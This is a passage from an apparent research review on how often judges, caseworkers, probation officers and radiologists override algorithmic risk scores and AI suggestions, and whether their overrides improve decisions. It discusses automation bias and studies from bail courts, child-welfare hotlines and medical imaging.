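American judges override scores more often than ICE officers do. Virginia uses a tool that recommends alternatives to prison for some offenders. Judges there rejected 57 percent of its recommendations for an alternative and 27 percent of its recommendations against one, according to figures Hausman cites. In a study of criminal bail, judges rejected 12 percent of release recommendations and over half of detention recommendations. Hausman knows of no setting besides ICE where officials virtually never override recommendations to detain, and suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence from their superiors may explain the pattern there.

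*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk tools in criminal courts, including the first randomised trial with real judges. The trial covered 1,891 cases and used the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based tool for pretrial decisions. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. Their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of the control group.

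People can follow 70 percent of a tool's recommendations even if it influenced far fewer of their decisions, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose a tool recommends release in 80 percent of cases, and a judge who never sees its recommendations also releases 80 percent of defendants. If the judge's decisions are uncorrelated with the recommendations, both will be release in 64 percent of cases and detention in 4 percent, so they will match in 68 percent.

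The review concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and finds no sign that judges rely on them too much. It cites an analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in imprisonment, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The influence of Virginia's risk tool shrank over time.

Albright found larger effects for Kentucky's bail recommendations, as did Hausman at ICE. In both cases, the authorities changed which action the tool recommended rather than giving officials a risk prediction for the first time, and officials may have understood the change as a new policy. The modest effects in the review mostly come from courts adopting a tool, so both findings could be right.

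Most of the 15 Pennsylvania criminal court judges interviewed for *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) never looked at the sentencing tool introduced there in July 2020. Pruss also interviewed probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The tool adds up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions and sorts defendants into low, typical and high risk. Judges see neither the points nor the category. If the risk is low or high, a small box on the sentencing form is marked "Additional Information", which is a recommendation to order a report on the defendant's background. Otherwise the box is marked "NA".

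Only two of the judges regularly consulted the box, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision. Several asked Pruss to show them where the box was on the form. One didn't believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. These judges probably knew more about the tool than most, because people interested in a subject are more likely to agree to an interview about it. The commission's own analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

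Many of these judges had doubts about algorithms, but a small majority supported using risk tools somewhere in the justice system. Their main complaint was that this tool was useless to them, because it was meant to help them decide whether to order a report and they had already settled that for themselves. Some ordered one for every trial, and others almost never did. In several counties the reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might have to spend that time in jail.

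An earlier version of the tool showed judges the score and how it compared with other people's, but the commission removed both after years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias. Over half the judges told Pruss they would have preferred different information, such as how the tool reached its assessment or how different sentences affect reoffending.

An override rate for these courts would be meaningless because judges can comply with the form or override it without looking at it. A judge who orders a report for every trial would be logged as complying with every box marked "Additional Information", and one who never orders a report would be logged as overriding them all.

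### What caseworkers in Douglas County said about the score

Recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, show how staff respond to a score while making a decision. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The teams decided whether to send each report for investigation or close it. The meetings were part of a randomised trial, so only some teams had access to the score.

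The program used 460 pieces of data to predict whether the child would be removed from home within two years, and converted the result into a score from 1 to 20. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, and those with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance. The screen showed the score and the predicted rate of removal.

Caseworkers had three hours of training. The trainers told them that the score came from past child-welfare and benefit records, took no account of the new report, and did not require any particular decision. The score was an indication by the definition used here.

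The order of the meeting also put the caseworkers' own judgement first. They looked up the family's history, read the new report and discussed what to do. The teams with access to the score opened it only after this discussion, and were supposed to consider it before making a final decision. On average they spent about 12 minutes on a report.

Caseworkers accepted scores that matched their own view, and Eiermann and colleagues found no instance in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team's decision. Caseworkers found scores in the middle of the range useless. An 8 didn't help a team that was unsure about a difficult report, and another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The predicted removal rate beside the score could have given them more information, but they discussed only the score.

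They talked most about scores they disagreed with, and usually explained why they thought the program must be wrong. Some made a game of guessing the score before seeing it. One guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8".

The caseworkers gave three kinds of explanation: they thought the program gave too much weight to the past, was too sensitive to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, or lacked information about the situation. In four cases they closed a report because the family was already in contact with social workers or a parent had been referred to a substance-abuse counsellor. In another, they argued that the score reflected allegations against a biological parent, although the child was now spending nights with a step-parent.

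Some of these are good reasons to depart from a score. A caseworker who relied on an injury described in the new report, for example, was using information the program had no access to. Other explanations were weaker. One team closed a report with a score of 19 partly because the family's problems were "from the past", but the score was high because families with such a past more often lose their children later. Caseworkers also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the program did not use those records.

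Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of the score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to reconsider, because nobody could rule out that the child's cuts came from abuse. In the other, a team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because colleagues were already reviewing an earlier report about the same child. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable with closing it, so the team alerted those colleagues and proposed investigating both reports together. Dividing these two cases by 207 would understate the score's influence, because many of the teams never saw a score.

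The teams' decisions had no significant statistical association with the scores. Resistance to the program would not by itself explain this, because if the caseworkers had been judging the same danger the program measured, they should have investigated high-scoring families more often even without seeing a score. One possible explanation is that the program estimated the chance of removal over two years, while the caseworkers asked whether the current report justified an investigation. The sample may also have been too small to reveal a weak association.

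The trial gives a better estimate of the score's influence because it compares teams with and without access to the score. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published the results in 2025. According to Eiermann and colleagues' summary, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. The two decisions that changed in the transcripts also moved towards investigating. Caseworkers may find it harder to close a report after seeing a high score for the child.

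A score can be useful even if it has only a small effect on decisions. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports another randomised trial in child protection, in which workers made better use of an algorithm's predictions without following them mechanically. These workers understood what data the algorithm used and had information of their own to add. The Douglas County caseworkers also had their own information, but some had not read the training materials and did not know which records the program used.

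### Comparing the rates

The figures from these systems count quite different things:

| System | What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | Risk levels that police officers left unchanged | 95% | A 2014 thesis, cited by Eticas Foundation |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Risk levels that validators left unchanged | 95% or more | An official's estimate to AlgorithmWatch |
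| ICE tool, before June 2017 | Release recommendations that officers rejected | Well over half | Hausman |
| ICE tool, before June 2017 | Detention recommendations that officers rejected | Almost none | Hausman |
| Public Safety Assessment trial | Recommendations that judges followed | 70% | Dyevre and Shahvaroughi |

Even if everyone counted the same thing, a high rate of agreement could have several causes. The score may be accurate, so staff rarely have a reason to reject it. Staff may share the preferences built into the tool, as ICE officers did when their tool recommended detention. They may also defer to a score they would have questioned if they had thought about it.

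Agreement may also be high because most cases are easy. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases, and in 900 of them the right decision is so obvious that the program and any sensible official would agree. In the other 100, staff reject the score half the time. The office will report 95 percent agreement, the same figure as for VioGén, even though its staff are highly independent in doubtful cases. A second office with 1,000 difficult cases could also report 95 percent because its staff barely examine them.

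A log of overrides is not enough to separate these explanations. An office could report its override rate for difficult cases alone, if someone identifies those cases before seeing the score. It could ask staff to record their own view before seeing the score, as the Douglas County teams in effect did, and count how often they change it. Or it could withhold the score from some staff at random, as the Colorado and bail trials did.

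These rates probably won't carry over to language models that read the case file. The Douglas County caseworkers could often say, correctly, that the program's score did not take into account the report in front of them, but they could not say that about a model that had read the report. Eiermann and colleagues name this as an open question. Staff might override such a model less often because they have fewer facts that it lacks, or more often because they can check its reading of the report against their own.

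## Do people override the right cases?

To judge whether people override the right scores, researchers need to know which scores were wrong. They seldom do, because a forecast about a family or a defendant can take years to prove wrong, and an agency could hardly justify an experiment that showed its staff false scores about real children. In Allegheny County, a software fault accidentally showed staff such scores.

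### Wrong scores on the Allegheny hotline

When a call came in, the county's program looked up the records of the people in the household. After the launch in August 2016, some of these lookups wrongly returned zero, so the program might treat a father with three jail bookings as having none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with the scores shown on screen.

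Their 2020 paper excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 calls. Staff investigated 66 percent of the calls labelled "mandatory screen-in", which they could close only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 57 percent of the calls that were given this label in error.

The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 percent of the others. The two rates would have been the same if staff had followed the displayed score. Staff also seem to have chosen well, since more than half of their investigations of the underestimated calls led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15 percent of their investigations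 of the other calls in that range.

In a later version of the study, De-Arteaga and colleagues break down 10,946 calls from after the launch. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent of them, too high in 24 percent and correct in 22 percent, although most of the errors were small. The glitch removed the "mandatory" label from 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have had it, and staff investigated those calls about as often as the ones that kept it. This is good evidence that staff avoided omission errors.

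The evidence on commission errors is much weaker, because the glitch wrongly added the label to only 41 calls. If the 57 percent in the first version is based on about as few calls, its margin of error is around plus or minus 15 percentage points, and the true rate may be no lower than 66 percent. Staff may even have shown automation bias on the 41 calls. They investigated these calls more often than similar calls without the label, and those investigations led to services less often, but neither difference was statistically significant by the researchers' standard.

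The underestimated calls also probably involved families with longer histories, because a query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family with no records. The later version therefore compares calls with the same correct score and accounts for the month, the type of allegation and the staff member. The odds of an investigation were still about 1.7 times as high for underestimated calls. Once staff had investigated, the odds that the county would offer services or reopen an old case were about 2.8 times as high. These families appear to have been at higher risk than even the correct score indicated, and staff treated them accordingly.

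This doesn't mean anyone noticed a wrong score. A screener who opened the father's file and saw three jail bookings could decide to investigate without wondering whether the program had counted them. But staff did pay some attention to the tool. After the launch, they investigated 77 percent of the calls that deserved the "mandatory" label, up from 65 percent before, and 49 percent of the rest, down from 61 percent.

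Oddly, investigations rose even for calls that had lost the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that most of these calls still had fairly high scores on the screen, and that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general. If so, introducing the tool influenced decisions partly by changing what staff looked for, whatever score a particular family received.

The researchers offer several reasons why staff coped so well. Staff heard the allegations and could look up the correct records themselves, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. The screen also showed no explanation of the score. A list of the program's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have convinced staff they did not need to open the file. The researchers cannot separate these explanations because the study is retrospective and nobody has been able to reproduce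 the glitch.

It also leaves most overrides unexamined. Only 41 of the 932 "mandatory" labels shown on screen were errors, so most of the labelled calls that staff closed must have had correctly calculated labels. Some of those closures were probably sensible, since most families with the highest scores did not lose their children, but the glitch provides no way to tell which.

### Smaller racial gaps

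Overrides on the hotline also narrowed the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced. After the launch, staff investigated 62 percent of calls involving a Black child and 53 percent of other calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculate that if the county had investigated the same number of calls, choosing those with the highest displayed scores, the rates would have been 66 and 51 percent. Staff responded to the score in much the same way for both groups, and the gap was smaller because they also relied on other information.

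*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) found a larger effect over four years of decisions on the same hotline. The tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children, and staff reduced it to 9. In interviews, staff said they considered the family's whole situation and allowed for what the tool left out.

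A smaller racial gap may be good in itself, especially if the records behind the score reflect past discrimination, but it doesn't show that the overrides were accurate. An office could also narrow the gap by closing calls about Black children at random, which would leave some of them in danger.

### Bail judges who do worse than the tool

Judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States seem to have overridden their tool poorly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool gave the judges one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest, and it recommended release or detention. The judges rejected 12 percent of the release recommendations and 54 percent of the detention recommendations.

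The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only those two risks, so their decisions are easier to assess than criminal sentences, which may also reflect how much punishment the judge thinks the offender deserves.

It would still be unfair to compare a judge directly with the tool, because a strict judge who releases few people may see less misconduct than a lenient judge with better judgement. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

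1. They take the judge's release rate, say 80 percent, and measure how many of the people the judge released missed court or were arrested again.
2. They rank all defendants by risk score and imagine that the tool releases the 80 percent with the lowest scores.
3. They estimate how many of those people would have missed court or been arrested, and compare the two rates.

In this comparison, a judge who overrides the tool only because they prefer to be lenient or strict in general will have the same misconduct rate as the tool. The rate will be lower if the judge is better than the tool at recognising risky defendants.

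The third step is difficult because judges jailed some of the people the tool would release, so nobody knows what those people would have done if released. The researchers can't assume that they would have behaved like the people the judges did release, because the judges may have had good reasons for jailing them that the score did not reflect.

The court's rota provides a way around this because, within a given shift, it assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges dealt with similar defendants. Suppose that when judges release 70 percent of low-score defendants, 10 percent of those they release miss court or get arrested, and that this rises to 11 percent for judges who release 80 percent and 12 percent for those who release 90 percent. Extending a line through these points to a release rate of 100 percent gives an estimated 13 percent for the whole group,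 including the people in jail. The researchers drew such a line for each of a range of score cut-offs.

Extending a line beyond the data is risky, but this extension was short because many judges released nearly all low-score defendants. The main result also barely changed when the researchers extended the line only to the most lenient judge and made the assumptions most favourable to the judges about the remaining defendants.

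Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides raised the share of released people who missed court or were arrested by 2.4 percentage points, compared with letting the tool choose the same number of people to release. After allowing for chance variation, they estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool. They report the same share in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

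Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than chance at choosing whom to release. The researchers estimate that 14.7 percent of defendants would have missed court or been arrested if the city had released everyone. Among the people the judges did release, the figure was 15.9 percent. The 70 percent figure is much less certain than the 90 percent figure. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40 percent.

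### What the better judges do

About 10 percent of the judges did better than the tool. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a more skilled and a less skilled group. The more skilled group only approximates the top 10 percent, because the data on each judge are too noisy to identify with certainty which judges beat the tool.

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, and they used the facts already in the score, such as age and criminal record, in nearly the same way. They differed in how they used other information. The less skilled judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people whom pretrial staff had flagged for an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these flags predicted misconduct.

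Unrelated cases also affected the less skilled judges. After they heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The more skilled judges showed no detectable reaction.

The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's usual decisions from the facts used in the score. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of their own habits, and the more skilled judges did better than theirs. When less skilled judges departed from their usual practice because they saw something special in a case, they tended to make the decision worse. Dawes, Faust and Meehl described this pattern when they argued that people see too many broken legs.

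Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey about how they decide whether to require money bail. The more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and the defendant's finances, and less to race. They also tended to have smaller racial gaps in their release decisions. Years on the bench and a law degree made no detectable difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the more skilled group.

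The better judges ordered supervision and drug or alcohol treatment more often, and relied less on money bail. If those conditions kept some risky defendants from offending, the comparison overstates how well these judges recognised low-risk ones.

### A trial in which the judge did better

The randomised bail trial of the Public Safety Assessment appears to give the opposite result. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse its interim data from Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges either required cash bail or released the defendant without a deposit. Judges agreed with the tool's recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases when they saw it, and in 69.9 percent when they didn't. Seeing the recommendations did not make judges noticeably better at rejecting the wrong ones. But the tool alone would have done worse than the judges did, whether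 or not they saw its recommendation.

The tool made more errors than judges partly because it was stricter. It recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while judges required it in about 25 percent. The researchers counted a bail decision as an error if the person would not have offended or missed court after release without bail. About 5 percent of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. If roughly that many would have committed one after release without bail, a tool that recommends bail for 36 percent must be wrong about at least 31 percent of defendants, even if it ranks them perfectly. A judge who requires bail for 25 percent is wrong about at most 30 percent, even if none of the people required to post bail would have committed a violent crime.

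On that measure, the judges were very unlikely to do worse than the tool, however badly they predicted violence. Angelova and colleagues remove this advantage by giving the tool the same release rate as the judge. The two studies may therefore not conflict. The Wisconsin tool may have ranked defendants as well as the judges did but recommended cash bail at too low a level of risk. The trial gives a good reason to override the tool's recommendations, but raising the cut-off could also have reduced the use of cash bail.

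Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it too did worse. The paper dates from October 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

### Parole and probation officers

Parole and probation officers override scores to change how closely they supervise someone. In Georgia, a tool rates people leaving prison from 1 to 10. It recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines 8,352 people whose scores were next to one of these cut-offs. Officers overrode the recommendation for 2,195 of them.

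When officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended, people were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years than similar people for whom officers followed the tool. When officers chose lighter supervision, the rearrest rate did not differ significantly. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that strict overrides reduce reoffending and that lenient ones save resources without increasing it.

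The first conclusion is doubtful, because officers did not choose people for strict overrides at random. The authors argue that officers picked riskier people, which would make the true benefit larger. But the people officers picked were also slightly older and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies, property crimes and drugs, and such people are generally less likely to be arrested again. The estimate shrank from 8 points to 5 as the authors accounted for more of these differences, and it might shrink further with better data. Their tables also give inconsistent counts of strict and lenient overrides.

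Even if strict supervision reduces reoffending, that does not show that the score was wrong, because strict supervision might have helped anyone with the same score, including people whose scores the officers did not override. To show that officers chose the right people, the study would have to find that supervision helped those people more than it would have helped others.

Studies of whether overrides improve prediction have been less favourable. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten reported in 2016 that US federal probation officers overrode about a tenth of risk levels, nearly always raising them and often for people convicted of sex offences. The adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo found in 2012 that overrides in Ontario also weakened predictions, particularly for sex offenders. An officer may reasonably want to watch a sex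 offender more closely because a new offence would be so serious, but that is a reason to change the supervision and not the estimated risk.

These studies have the opposite problem from the Georgia study. Suppose an officer correctly sees that a man is more dangerous than his score suggests and raises his risk level, and the extra supervision keeps him from reoffending. A study of prediction will count the override as a mistake, because he was rated high and did not reoffend, while a study like the Georgia one will count it as a success. To find out whether officers override the right cases, an agency would have to let them record their own risk ratings without changing the supervision, at least for some people chosen at random.

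### Radiologists and laboratory experiments

Medical images avoid some of these problems because the disease is already present or absent when the doctor looks, and the doctor's answer does not change that. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI prediction, with the patient's clinical history, with both, or with neither.

Unlike the AI predictions, the clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses on average, so the radiologists did have useful information that the AI lacked. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid mistakes such as double counting, it would usually be better to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them work on it together.

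Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, found that across 106 experiments, people with AI assistance did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions rather than creating something, such as a text. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

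An experiment by Green and Chen fits this pattern. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants who received algorithmic advice predicted reoffending more accurately than those who did not, but still clearly less accurately than the algorithm. Participants in such experiments usually see only the facts that the algorithm used. They can't listen to a call or open a file, so almost any override must come from weighing the same facts differently, a task at which formulas have the advantage.

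If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found holds, people will find it harder to improve on models as the models get better. The experiments they pooled are from 2023 or earlier, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. A person with information the model lacks could still help, but would have to use it more selectively than most of the bail judges did.

Studies of other professions also find both good and bad overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. In another study, most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

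### Why the results differ

The Allegheny staff and the bail judges faced different kinds of error. The hotline scores were wrong because the program had misread records, an error staff could catch by checking the file. A bail score can be calculated correctly and still be wrong about a particular defendant, because people are hard to predict. To catch that kind of error, a judge has to predict better than the formula, which studies since Meehl's day have generally found people bad at. Good overrides on the hotline are therefore poor evidence that the same staff could improve on a score that worked as intended.

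People do not always correct calculation errors either. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts, where people sometimes miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but they became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low.

The results also depend on how a correct decision is measured. In Allegheny, the measure was whether the county later decided to offer services. That decision is another official's judgement, and it exists only for families that staff chose to investigate. In the bail studies, the measure was whether the defendant missed a hearing or was arrested again. Arrests are also an imperfect measure, because police never learn of many crimes and search harder for crime in some places than in others.

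When officials have several aims, a study that measures only one outcome can make a difference in aims look like a bad prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in Virginia departed from the sentencing tool more often for some offenders than for others, depending on age, marital status and employment, usually to give a lighter sentence. A judge who keeps a young offender out of prison may accept that the risk is high and still think prison would be unjust. The same judges also departed from the tool to give Black offenders longer sentences, which is much harder to defend as a difference in aims.

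The information available to staff varied just as much. Allegheny's screeners could question the caller and search hundreds of items in the county's records. The bail judges usually decided from a short report before the hearing, which took less than five minutes and often involved no questions to the defendant. Their private information was often little more than an address, a missing telephone number or a pretrial officer's note. The study cannot show whether a judge who spent half an hour with each defendant would override the tool more wisely or just find more misleading details to react to.

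Finally, many of the Allegheny staff had learned to screen calls without a score, while the bail judges worked in a city that had supplied risk scores since the mid-2000s. That early practice may have taught the screeners what to look for in a file. The bail study offers little support for this idea, since judges with more years of experience did no better, but it did not record which judges had worked without scores. None of these studies compared people trained with and without a score on the same cases, so this explanation is still a plausible guess.

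## Why do people follow a score that they are free to reject?

Some people follow a wrong score because they misjudge the case, either by not looking at the evidence against the score or by giving it too little weight. Others judge the case correctly but follow the score anyway, because rejecting it would expose them to blame or take an extra hour. The two groups look the same in a log of decisions, but they need different remedies. Training may help a supervisor who overlooks a bruise in the notes, but it will do little for one who has read the notes and thinks the family is safe, yet fears the headlines if a child with a score of 18 came to harm.

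### Errors of judgement in flight simulators

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people use a fallible automated aid when they also have instruments that are always right. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes how eighty students each completed eight simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when the plane passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were completely accurate.

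The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors), even though the instruments contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

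Even so, the aid improved performance overall. The average numbers of correct responses, some of them worked out here from Skitka's totals and error counts, were:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

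Each correct announcement added about 0.13 correct responses, and each faulty one removed about 0.52. If the students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping once about a fifth of its announcements were faulty. This calculation weights all events equally, which is reasonable for coloured buttons but not for emergencies such as engine fires.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. It was right 94 percent of the time, and their average estimate was about 82 percent. They may have stopped checking the gauges regularly once the aid was monitoring them. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots of planes with electronic displays, define automation bias in a similar way, as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively searching for information.

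Trained pilots made a similar mistake. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. Shutting it down was therefore an error by their own standard, which is good evidence of a failure of judgement.

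Skitka suggested several causes to the magazine. People like to save mental effort, and they try less hard when they share a task, perhaps even with a computer. They may also feel less responsible for the result, or treat the computer as an authority. Nobody was going to punish a student for missing a gauge, so any feeling of reduced responsibility came from the students themselves rather than from a need to shift blame.

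### Wrong suggestions to doctors

Recent medical experiments test the same tendency in people who make such judgements for a living. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a grade for each image. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

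| Experience of the radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the images that came with wrong suggestions. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones instead of with no suggestion, so its gaps include the benefit of good advice and overstate the harm of bad advice. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they think is an AI's advice and cannot show how they would use a real product in a clinic.

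Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, had 40 clinicians decide from MRI scans whether each of 200 knee ligaments was torn. Every clinician read the scans both with and without an AI's diagnosis. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, but Wang and colleagues attribute 45.5 percent of the errors that clinicians made with AI to automation bias, which affected clinicians at every level of expertise.

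That percentage is a share of the few errors that remained with the AI. In 1,000 readings, the clinicians would make about 128 errors without the AI and 36 with it. Automation bias would account for about 16 of the 36. If the clinicians would have avoided those 16 on their own, the AI prevented more than six errors for each one it caused.

In July 2026, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published an experiment that used a commercial AI tool and its real mistakes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten specialists read mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with the tool, which marked suspicious areas and scored each one. Of the 60 cases analyzed, 14 were cancers that the tool had missed. The typical reader found 71 percent of these cancers alone but only 39 percent with the tool.

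False alarms had no such effect. In 14 healthy cases where the tool had marked something, readers correctly cleared 39 percent with the tool, up from 21 percent without it. One likely reason is that a false alarm shows the reader what to check, while a missed cancer leaves the whole image to search. Low scores may also have reassured readers. For one healthy woman, the tool marked three areas but scored them at 35 percent or less, and the number of readers who wanted to recall her fell from six without the tool to two with it.

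Both results could also have a simpler cause, which is that readers became less willing to recall anyone in the second round. They would then miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Chen's team always ran the unaided round first, so the order might have contributed to any such shift.

The doctors in these experiments didn't risk a lawsuit or a patient's life by disagreeing with the AI, so the results are evidence that people follow wrong advice even when they have no blame to avoid. The doctors may still have followed the AI to save effort, because looking closely at an image takes time in an experiment too.

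### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

As a program improves, each remaining error becomes harder to catch, even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a screener notices something odd in a file, and this oddity is 20 times as common when the score is wrong as when it is right. If the program is wrong in 1 case in 10, the oddity raises the probability that this score is wrong from 10 percent to 69 percent. If the program is wrong in 1 case in 1,000, the same oddity raises it from 0.1 percent to only about 2 percent, so it is sensible for the screener to assume that the better program's score is right.

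Checking also becomes less rewarding as errors become rarer. If a proper check takes five minutes and always reveals any error present, the screener finds one error every 50 minutes of checking with the first program and one every 83 hours with the second. Somebody who meets an error once a year also gets little practice in recognising one. An official who gradually stops checking may be making a reasonable choice about how to spend the day, so this is where errors of judgement are hardest to distinguish from responses to incentives.

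Catching a smaller share of errors does not necessarily make decisions worse. If a program makes 100 errors and staff catch 60, 40 get through. If a better program makes 10 errors and staff catch only 1, 9 get through. But those 9 may include an error that any careful reader would have noticed, and the lower total does not lessen the harm to the family affected.

Errors were common in the experiments. The flight aid was wrong or silent for 12 percent of events, the suggestions in Dratsch's main set were wrong 30 percent of the time, and the Nottingham tool was wrong in 28 of 60 cases. People who see that many mistakes have good reason to become suspicious, so the experiments may underestimate how often staff would miss a rare error in a tool that normally works. Allegheny's software fault fits this idea. It altered about three quarters of the hotline's scores, and staff may have learned to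 rely on the files because the scores so often failed to match them.

Small errors are also harder to catch. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers secretly moved 30 percent of an AI's mammogram grades by one category, so that the wrong grades still looked plausible. The six radiologists often followed them, but a group that small gives only a rough idea of how others would behave.

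The argument about rarity applies better to mistakes such as a misread record or an overlooked tumour than to forecasts of behaviour, which are often wrong even when the program works as intended.

### Sharing the blame in Kentucky

Even a person who makes no error of judgement may follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright tests for this using about 131,000 Kentucky bail cases from March 2011 to June 2013. In June 2011, a state law added a recommendation of leniency for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. If the recommendation protected judges from blame, lenient decisions should have become more common for those defendants only.

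Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for these defendants, from 31 percent. There was no such rise for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

Albright also compares defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Judges were more lenient to those just below it even before the law, partly because a "moderate" label sounds better than a "high" one. The difference in the share who avoided money bail was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 points afterwards, so the estimated effect of the recommendation is 6.2 points. This is an increase of roughly 40 percent over the 16 percent of defendants just above the cut-off who avoided money bail. Judges seem to have ignored the risk level in about a fifth of cases before the law, and allowing for this gives Albright's final range of 30 to 40 percent.

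Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for defendants who were obviously low-risk: those who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no earlier convictions, missed hearings or other risk factors. Judges had little need of a program to see that these defendants were low-risk, so the rise is hard to explain if the recommendation worked by informing judges.

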